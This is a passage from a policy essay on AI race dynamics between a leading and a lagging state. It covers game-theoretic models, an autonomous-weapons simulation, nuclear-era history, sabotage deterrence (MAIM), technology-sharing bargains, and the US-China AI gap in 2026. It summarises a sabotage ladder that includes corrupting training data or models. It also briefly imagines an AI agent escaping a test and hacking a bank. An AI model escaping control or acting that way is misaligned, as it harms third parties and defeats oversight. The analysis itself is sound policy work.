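A rival might also use its fear to extract further promises. Once the leader has shown that it can bind itself, the rival may demand commitments on trade or allies and threaten war if the leader refuses. *Demonstrating Restraint* leaves this as an open problem and suggests looking for devices that can enforce only reasonable commitments, such as respect for sovereignty. The paper mainly answers the charge of weakness by arguing that restraint serves the leader's interest. A preventive war would be extremely damaging even for the winner, and a state that never intended to subjugate its rival loses little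 by giving up the ability to do so.

The leader must also judge the laggard's intentions from its behaviour. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which rewarding every cooperative act gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate for the time being, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of good intentions. If the leader shares technology whenever the laggard slows down, it may get a slower race without learning whether the laggard has become less hostile.

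Some resistance from the laggard may make the leader's promises more informative. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds that a declining state can get more honest signals from a rising one by containing it in limited ways short of war, because a hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, similarly find that limited conflict can help rivals build trust and avoid a larger one. A leader should therefore not assume that its assurances have failed because the laggard keeps spying on it, builds up its own defences or courts the leader's allies. The laggard may be protecting itself in case the promise is false, and that protection lets it wait to see whether the leader keeps its word.

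## Whether staying ahead is enough to prevent a race

A leading state that cannot make its promises believable may prefer to rely on its lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has said the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead.

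### The case for leadership

The best argument for staying ahead is that a wide lead makes everyone safer. A state that is far behind can't win by cutting corners on safety, so it has little reason to accept the danger, and the leader has time for tests that it would skip in a close race. A leader with a one-year lead can spend eight months testing a system and still be four months ahead.

Several models support this argument. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard waits if its technology hardly ever works, no matter how much it fears its rival. In the example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the leader's safety level rises from 0.22 to 1 as its lead grows.

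In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader also becomes more careful as it pulls ahead. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the leader pauses once the capability gap (Δ) is above about 0.29, whatever the laggard does. It pauses even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than an ordinary defeat. At that gap it would win 95 percent of races in which both states made the same choice, so extra speed is worth less to it than avoiding a 15 percent risk of ruining its own victory.

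But a leader may not use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its leaders learned how far behind Germany was. A national lead also does little for a company whose closest competitor is in the same country. If two American laboratories are a month apart, being a year ahead of every foreign laboratory gives neither much extra time. And Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States is not guaranteed to win the race.

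### Does a distant laggard give up?

Not every model predicts that staying ahead will prevent a race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider lead makes the laggard harder to stop. The table shows a laggard whose rival has paused, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The third column gives the cost of a catastrophe, C, above which the laggard pauses too. The last column shows how this threshold would change under a different assumption about accidents.

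| Capability gap, Δ | Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses, and if it races | C needed to stop it | C needed if every reckless attempt could cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 12%, 38% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7%, 2.9% | 4.1 | 0.1 |

At the widest gap, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points. The laggard still races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as a safe win would be good.

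This is because only the winner can cause a disaster in this model. A laggard that races at Δ = 0.5 wins 2.9 percent of the time and loses control in 15 percent of those wins, so it adds a risk of only 0.4 percent. As the laggard falls further behind, both the benefit and the risk of racing shrink, but the risk shrinks faster. Cutting corners accounts for 39 percent of the laggard's chance of winning at parity and 77 percent at Δ = 0.5.

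The last column instead assumes that a laggard that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, whether or not it wins. A distant laggard then gives up even if it hardly fears a disaster, because it would run the full risk for almost no chance of winning.

The original model also leaves out the expense of racing, and including a modest one changes the result. With C = 1 and no such expense, racing against a paused leader improves the laggard's payoff by 0.07 at parity, 0.15 at Δ = 0.2 and 0.01 at Δ = 0.5. If the expense lowered the laggard's payoff by 0.1, the laggard would race only when the gap Δ was between about 0.02 and 0.27. This resembles the pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where the laggards that could still win are the dangerous ones.

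Even without these changes, a wide lead makes the race safer. If the laggard races and the leader pauses, the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent at parity, 5.7 percent with a lead of Δ = 0.2 and 0.4 percent with a lead of Δ = 0.5. So a leader needs to know how much danger the laggard's programme adds, as well as whether the laggard has given up. A distant laggard may add almost no danger by trying to build superintelligence, but if it has an unreliable missile-warning system, that system could start a war by mistake however large the leader's advantage in AI.

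A leader also can't go from a tie to a wide lead without first holding a smaller one. That smaller lead may turn an equal rival into one that is losing but still able to gamble.

### How a lead affects military spending

A new weapon can change the balance of power so much that rivals often compete for technological superiority. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme of the 1980s that could have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear forces if it had succeeded. A state that expects to lose that much may not be able to ignore a rival's lead.

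Even so, a wide lead may hold spending down. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds that the leader outspends the follower and that both sides tend to devote more resources to a new weapon when the follower catches up.

More spending on research does not necessarily increase the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, research is how a laggard learns to use its technology safely, so hiring more scientists is a less worrying response to a wide lead than cancelling tests.

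#### A simulated race for autonomous weapons

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) describes an arms race simulated by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in which a "hegemon" and a weaker state with a faster-growing economy build up autonomous weapons over 30 years. Each state watches the other's stock, which it may misjudge by about 25 percent, and orders more weapons to keep the margin it wants. The hegemon starts with more and better systems. It also uses more people to operate each one, which represents its stricter ethical standards.

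The researchers ran the model 5,000 times with different budgets, growth rates, delays and other uncertain quantities. They counted an arms race whenever a state's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. To decide the winner, they multiplied each state's number of systems at the end by their average effectiveness and picked the state with the higher total.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the hegemon won | Other runs the hegemon won |
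|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both states limit autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| The hegemon restricts its rival's funding and technology | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Each state restricts the other | 0% | No races | 97% |

The abstract says that "most" runs led to races, but in the results about 40 percent did. Races were more likely when the rival started with weak forces and when both states reacted quickly to each other. They became more intense when the rival approached or overtook the hegemon in quality.

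The limit on autonomy required a human to approve each action before the system carried it out. It led to fewer races but made the hegemon more likely to lose them. States that could no longer compete on quality competed on numbers, and the rival could afford more weapons because it needed fewer people to operate them.

Cutting off the rival's access to money, skilled scientists and components such as chips and sensors looks much more effective, but the results depend on which of these the hegemon restricts. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, tests the measures separately. When the hegemon restricted only scientists and components, races still occurred in 35 percent of runs, and it won 18 percent of them, compared with 24 percent when it did nothing. When it restricted only funding, races fell to 14 percent of runs, and it won 54 percent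 of them.

Most of the benefit therefore came from control over the rival's military budget, which a real leader rarely has. Wilmes and van Waas suggest an information campaign to turn the rival's public against "killer robots", but acknowledge that censorship could defeat it.

The percentages are not forecasts, because restrictions in the model always work and cost nothing, and the states can't negotiate, trade or fight. In two-thirds of the races in the thesis, at least one state spent more than 46 percent of its national income on defence. The simulation also can't show whether a wide lead discourages a laggard, because a rule makes the rival respond to the hegemon's weapons, and nothing the rival builds can cause a shared disaster. It suggests that a rival cut off from good technology may still race by building larger numbers of worse weapons.

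### The American nuclear monopoly

A wide lead does not always discourage the weaker side. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had destroyed two cities with them and had the factories to make more, but the Soviet Union kept working on its own bomb.

Instead, the Soviet Union hurried. It had started a small nuclear project during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin's government turned the project into a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The design closely followed an American one that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described to Soviet intelligence.

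The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations in which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would surrender its bombs, but only once the controls were working. No country could veto punishing a violator.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed before a system of controls was set up. Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, or the United States would have had to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December 1946 a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan failed. A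 more generous offer might have failed too, since Stalin's programme was already under way.

#### Why the lead did not discourage Stalin

The Soviet Union gained a great deal from building the bomb, even four years after the United States, because the bomb could still deter an American attack. Most models of technology races leave this out because they end when one side wins. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model, since in reality the loser might continue and build the technology too.

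The American lead was also weaker than it looked. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army occupied much of Eastern Europe. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

The Soviet nuclear programme took serious risks to catch up. Its first plutonium plant, in the Urals, dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The waste harmed Soviet citizens rather than Americans, so this was not a shared disaster, but it shows that a laggard may cut corners even when it is very far behind.

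The American nuclear monopoly also led some people to consider war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack. It responded to the Soviet bomb by committing to develop the hydrogen bomb, which intensified the race.

#### How far the analogy goes

An AI lead could last longer than the American nuclear lead did, because AI systems can speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs. A leader might also use advanced AI to disable a rival's programme before the rival caught up, so coming second could be worth much less than it was for the Soviet Union in 1949.

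In other ways, an AI lead is easier to lose than a lead in nuclear weapons. Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb, but Soviet industry still had to produce plutonium. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

The nuclear case is therefore better evidence about military AI than about superintelligence, because a state that copies an autonomous drone two years late still has a useful drone. The nuclear race is also only one case, and the Soviet Union was an unusually capable and hostile laggard, with its own physicists and a huge territory. Other countries that could have built bombs decided not to.

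### What a laggard can do instead of racing

A laggard that has stopped racing can still try to catch up by stealing the leader's technology or copying it from products on the market. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. A leader that is two years ahead in research is only three months ahead in practice if its rival steals each new model and needs three months to put it to use. The leader then has little time for safety work, and the rival may not understand the stolen systems well enough to use them safely.

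A lead that makes racing hopeless can also make the laggard more willing to attack the leader. In the earlier example, the laggard would lose 100 if subjugated and 30 from a war. If the leader has a 40 percent chance of dominance, the chance of aggression must reach 75 percent to justify an attack. If a wider lead raises the chance of dominance to 100 percent, that threshold falls to 30 percent.

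Sabotage is more tempting than war because the laggard would lose less by trying it. Suppose a secret cyberattack would mean a loss of 5 for the laggard and have an even chance of stopping the leader. If the leader had a 40 percent chance of achieving dominance, the laggard would attack if it thought the leader was more than 25 percent likely to be aggressive. If dominance were certain, that threshold would fall to 10 percent.

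History offers some support for these fears, but many of the best-known nuclear examples involve proposed attacks by the stronger side. Russell wanted the United States to attack a Soviet Union that had no bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A laggard that attacks a leader has to fear retaliation from a stronger enemy, but this does not always deter it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it expected its position to get worse, and it lost the war.

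#### Using sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world with superintelligence threatens its rivals even if it fails, because it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a leading state that understood this would not attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

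Rivals could gradually increase the pressure:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. Rivals threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

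Defending a data centre against attack would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their data centres exposed, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. The standoff is meant to be temporary, giving states time to develop better ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

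Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that threatening mutual sabotage probably would not work. Rendall and colleagues, who cite them, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Officials might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to act. But they accept that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

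A rival must also judge when to attack, and a "destabilising" AI project is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. A rival that acts too early may attack a data centre that only runs a chatbot, while one that waits for proof may act too late. If AI progress is very fast, there may be little time between too early and too late.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often behave unpredictably, which would help a saboteur hide. But a leader that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and continue. If it recognises the sabotage, it may hide its work and speed up. A leader with a one-year lead would also still be ahead after sabotage that delayed it by six months.

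A credible threat against the leader limits what it can do with its lead, so a laggard has less need to race. Without one, a laggard that fears domination still has to choose between racing, fighting and trusting the leader.

### Trading technology for restraint

The leader can also give a laggard a reason to stop. Stafford and Trager examine a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research. For example, a leader might share well-tested software for medicine and industry with a laggard that agrees not to develop AGI.

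In the model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which has immediate benefits. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which would bring lasting benefits to the first state to reach it and lasting losses to the other. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

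Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to acting as they would without it, which may mean an open race.

Both states can benefit if the laggard leaves the research to the leader. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives working technology without paying for the research. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard can learn from the leader's mistakes.

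#### Why the gap has to be the right size

A laggard that is far enough behind stops research even without a deal if ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits. If the benefits are larger, it may continue however far behind it is, because the research is worth doing even if it never reaches the breakthrough. A wide lead then doesn't end the race, and the leader has to decide whether to offer a deal.

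When the stakes are high, staying ahead may prevent a race only at certain distances. In one numerical example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period, and winning raises it by 1.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Race |

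A laggard that is very close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race in exchange for the leader's discoveries. One that is very far behind would accept that deal, but the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share them.

Lower stakes can make the bargain impossible. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard in this example would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader would never offer one because it doesn't fear defeat enough. So a leader that persuades its rival that winning brings limited gains may also become less willing to share.

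Very valuable ordinary discoveries can also make a bargain impossible, no matter how far behind the laggard is. But if accidents would do serious harm and ordinary discoveries are not too valuable, the leader may share even with a laggard that is very far behind, to stop it from experimenting.

#### Why neither side needs to trust the other

The agreement is self-enforcing because the laggard can always return to the race. The leader keeps sharing its discoveries to prevent that return, and the laggard keeps to the agreement because it wants the next discovery.

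Paying the laggard often works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race before it falls that far behind, and a leader that expects it to return may never start paying. If the leader instead makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can still work under some conditions, including some where sharing technology does not.

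Giving the laggard access to a finished AI service is more like giving it money than sharing knowledge, because the laggard benefits from the service but may not learn how to build one. The gap can therefore grow. A leader that shares only products keeps more control, but its promise to keep sharing them becomes harder to believe.

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it may prefer not to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, since an accident would reveal the research. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it agrees to share one at fixed intervals instead. This arrangement is less stable, because a leader that has found nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

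#### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. The original American and Soviet proposal was mainly a ban on the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that it was discriminatory, and some of them could have built a bomb within a few years. The final 1968 treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

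The treaty does not prove that such bargains are safe. Some states gave up the bomb partly because an ally promised to protect them. Stafford and Trager cite research that found that countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most suppliers required countries to join non-proliferation agreements before helping them.

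An AI bargain would face a harder problem at the end of the race. In the model, the leader does not share the final discovery, and neither state can act after the breakthrough. The laggard has stopped racing and accepts the loss. A real laggard that expected the breakthrough to put it at the leader's mercy might refuse the bargain, or accept the technology and attack shortly before the end, but the model doesn't include attacks or sabotage. Sharing technology could therefore slow a race in its early stages, but a frightened laggard would also need some protection after the leader had won.

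### When a lead is enough

A lead can prevent a dangerous race by itself if all of these conditions hold:

- **The laggard has no gamble worth taking.** Its best version would hardly ever work, and it believes that using it would be dangerous.
- **Coming second is worth little.** Otherwise the laggard will continue for the sake of what it can still gain, as the Soviet Union did after 1945.
- **The lead is hard to copy.** The leader makes new advances faster than the laggard can steal or imitate them.
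- **The laggard can live with defeat.** If it can't, it must at least be unable to stop the leader by sabotage or war.
- **The leader uses the time.** It spends part of its lead on safety, and its own companies do not race each other instead.

AI is unlikely to fully meet the condition that coming second brings no benefit, since a better model is useful to a state whatever its rival has. A wide lead might persuade the trailing state to avoid the most dangerous research, but probably not to stop developing AI.

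The conditions also conflict with each other. A larger lead makes a gamble by the laggard less likely to succeed, but gives the laggard more reason to fear defeat. If the laggard can still attack the leader's data centres with hackers or missiles, the leader needs to offer assurances as its lead grows, even though its promises become harder to believe as it gets more powerful.

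## Applying the tests to the United States and China in 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but estimates of its lead range from almost nothing to a factor of 25. China is ahead in some areas, such as the use of factory robots. A laggard a few months behind has different incentives from one with no hope of catching up, so it matters what each estimate measures.

### How far behind is China?

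In casual use, chatbots from the two countries are now almost equally good. The website Arena scores models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. In May 2023 the best American model, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored over 1,300 and the best Chinese model under 1,000. A 300-point lead means that people prefer the higher-scoring model about 85 percent of the time. By March 2026 China had nearly closed the gap, according to Fortune's (2026) account of Stanford University's AI Index.

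American models have a clearer lead in difficult work. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that they were ahead in mathematics, programming and long tasks that AI agents carry out by themselves. He put China's best models "several months or more" behind. In November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimated the gap at six to nine months.

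The gap in computing capacity is much wider. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much as China, and the gap between their largest single sites is even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment on its buildings from satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the chips inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably there.

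Their best estimate is that Horinger has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each worth about three-quarters of an H100. Together they would provide less than two-thirds of Colossus 2's capacity. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, including some they smuggle in or rent abroad, so China's total is larger.

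The widest gap is in making chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, according to another Epoch AI analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's flagship chip has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

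Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer can, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of weaker chips, but communication between distant chips is slower. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this method until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to use it in 2028.

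Huawei's chips are still useful. TechNode reported in December 2026 that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was using Ascend 950 chips to handle a substantial share of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model for customers is easier than training a new frontier model, so this is better evidence that China can spread AI widely than that it can take the lead.

China's rapid construction of power plants could also help it narrow the gap, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026). But American companies have far more money to spend. The largest ones will invest about $670 billion in computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chan reported that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years.

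Military adoption is hardest to compare. The United States used AI to select targets in the Iranian campaign. Chan says China's armed forces have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, but China has not fought a large war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how well its systems would work. The military gap may be narrower than the computing gap, because a drone that follows a tank does not need a frontier model and China is very good at mass production.

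### Why the measures disagree

Some of these figures measure inputs to AI and others measure outputs. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match a given model by a factor of ten each year. A laggard with one-seventh of the leader's computing capacity could then match the leader's current model in about ten months. The rate is made up, but the example shows how a sevenfold gap in computing power can be consistent with a lead of less than a year. Distillation can shorten the delay further.

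The figures also cover different things. The 25-fold gap compares one year's output from two companies, while the sevenfold gap compares the capacity of two countries. Chip comparisons depend on the type of calculation. One of the Epoch AI analyses counts Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5 H100s, but the other implies a ratio of 3.5. Public tests also miss any model a developer keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

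The figure that matters most depends on the race. If AI systems start to do most AI research, the United States, with seven times as many chips as China, could run about seven times as many artificial researchers, and a lead of a few months might grow quickly. For military AI, the quality of models already available and factory capacity matter more, so China is closer to the United States.

In both races, China looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable laggard is the dangerous kind, but only if it greatly fears its rival's victory.

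### Do chip controls discourage, delay or spur China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies got around this by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them.

The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and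 Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that chips will be diverted.

These measures will probably delay China. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026) makes a similar forecast in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* and puts the earlier gap at three to six months. He notes that the US government and American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. But the rule is only a few weeks old, so nobody can measure its effect yet.

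There is little sign that the controls have discouraged China. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips. Beijing is also trying to do without American chips to force its own industry to develop, according to Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*. China would not accept the loss of those chips if it had given up the race.

In October, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would apply to some models, agents and computing clusters, but not to technology already public through open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The proposal suggests that China thinks it is ahead in some areas, or at least that it has technology worth protecting.

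#### Have the controls helped Huawei?

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that American restrictions have failed to slow China and may have spurred it on. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, also thought that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. He had an obvious commercial interest in selling chips to China, though he could still be right.

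It is hard to know what China would have done without the 2022 export controls. It was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips in 2015, when it published its industrial plan *Made in China 2025*. The controls gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but they also denied it the machines it needed to make better chips. So far, they have increased China's effort to make its own chips more than they have improved its results.

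Rhodium Group estimates how much the answer could matter by comparing a strict policy with a more commercial one, in which Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The table shows, for each policy, how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

| Growth in China's own chip production | Commercial policy | Strict policy |
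|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on China's chip production, the strict policy gives the United States a larger lead in both rows. But if the strict policy makes Chinese production grow strongly, the lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. The strict policy would still give a larger lead in 2027, about twelvefold, and that early lead might be decisive if AI began to improve itself around then.

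Rhodium Group expects the United States to muddle along between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep it from committing to either. That compromise could serve the United States badly, since Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance anyway.

#### Would a larger lead make China more careful?

Under the simple rule from earlier, chip controls encourage China to gamble by making it more likely to lose if it waits, but they also discourage a gamble by making a shortcut less likely to work. The net effect depends on what the controls block.

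Controls that block large training runs are therefore more likely to make a lagging state careful than controls that only hurt its economy or long-term prospects. Blocking training runs does less to prevent military shortcuts, because an army can remove human checks from an existing drone without buying new chips.

American companies also disagree about why the lead matters. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic as one of the main advocates of using the lead while it lasts. Anthropic wants limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced AI, but thinks the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. In an essay on possible futures in 2028, Anthropic argues that a large lead would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. Huang and his allies see self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development and want to keep China dependent on American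 computing power.

Anthropic's case depends on the leader using its extra time for safety. The company stands to gain commercially from having weaker competitors, and the American government has not promised to slow down.

The lead in chips also does not stop Chinese models from spreading. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure that gives America its advantage also hosts Chinese models. The new rule covers customers headquartered in China, so a Brazilian or American company could presumably still run an openly released Chinese model on Nvidia chips.

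### Which side is more constrained at home?

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five leading developers under California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

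Some of this unease has already affected politics. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November after their leaders campaigned against the influence of large technology companies, amid a backlash against new data centres. The Carnegie Endowment warns that limited grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition are making it harder to build in the United States. Wang thinks Americans must overcome their fears of AI to pull ahead.

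But these pressures have not yet produced much restraint. Companies are still building very fast, and the lawsuit only asks a court to stop them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, although he accepted the need for some guardrails. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that Trump is trying to stop even the states from regulating AI, and is pressing American allies to weaken their rules. A Democratic Congress may investigate the administration's policies from January, but the president can veto its bills.

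China's government faces no competitive election or independent court that could stop its AI programme, but it does restrict AI companies. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The measures do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they limit what ordinary users see much more than what a laboratory or an army can build.

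China's push for self-reliance is a more serious limit. A Chinese company that follows Beijing's wishes and uses Huawei chips instead of better American ones will train its models more slowly. The draft export controls could also stop some companies from deploying their best systems abroad. The Chinese government controls both policies and could reverse them quickly if it decided the race for general AI was urgent.

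| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Local opposition, permits and limited power | Fewer obstacles, but fewer good chips |
| Choosing chips | Can buy the best | American controls and Beijing's own preference for Chinese chips |
| Releasing models | Commercial and legal risk | Political review and possible export licences |
| Stopping a dangerous project | Courts, Congress, companies or the president could try | The party leadership could order it |

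The United States is more constrained than China because more people outside the government can object, but it is unclear whether it accepts less danger. Dodge and Hochberg warn that an agreement would bind only America, and they may turn out to be right. At present, though, neither government has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI systems can become, so there is no American pause for China to exploit.

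Chinese experts don't seem to expect one either. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who thinks Americans are pushing safety aside because they fear regulation would help China catch up. If officials in Beijing agree, American public opinion does little to reassure them.

### What the two governments have signalled

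#### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and both governments then announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

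The summit did not produce a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Both sides give up almost nothing by setting up the channel, so doing so proves little about their intentions, but using it could prove more. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. If the United States reported this promptly, it would admit a failure and might reveal what its systems could do. A state that hoped to benefit from such accidents would be less likely to report them. Even if the report revealed nothing about American intentions, it might stop the bank's owners from mistaking the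 accident for an attack.

#### November: guardrails and human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, without defining it specifically.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

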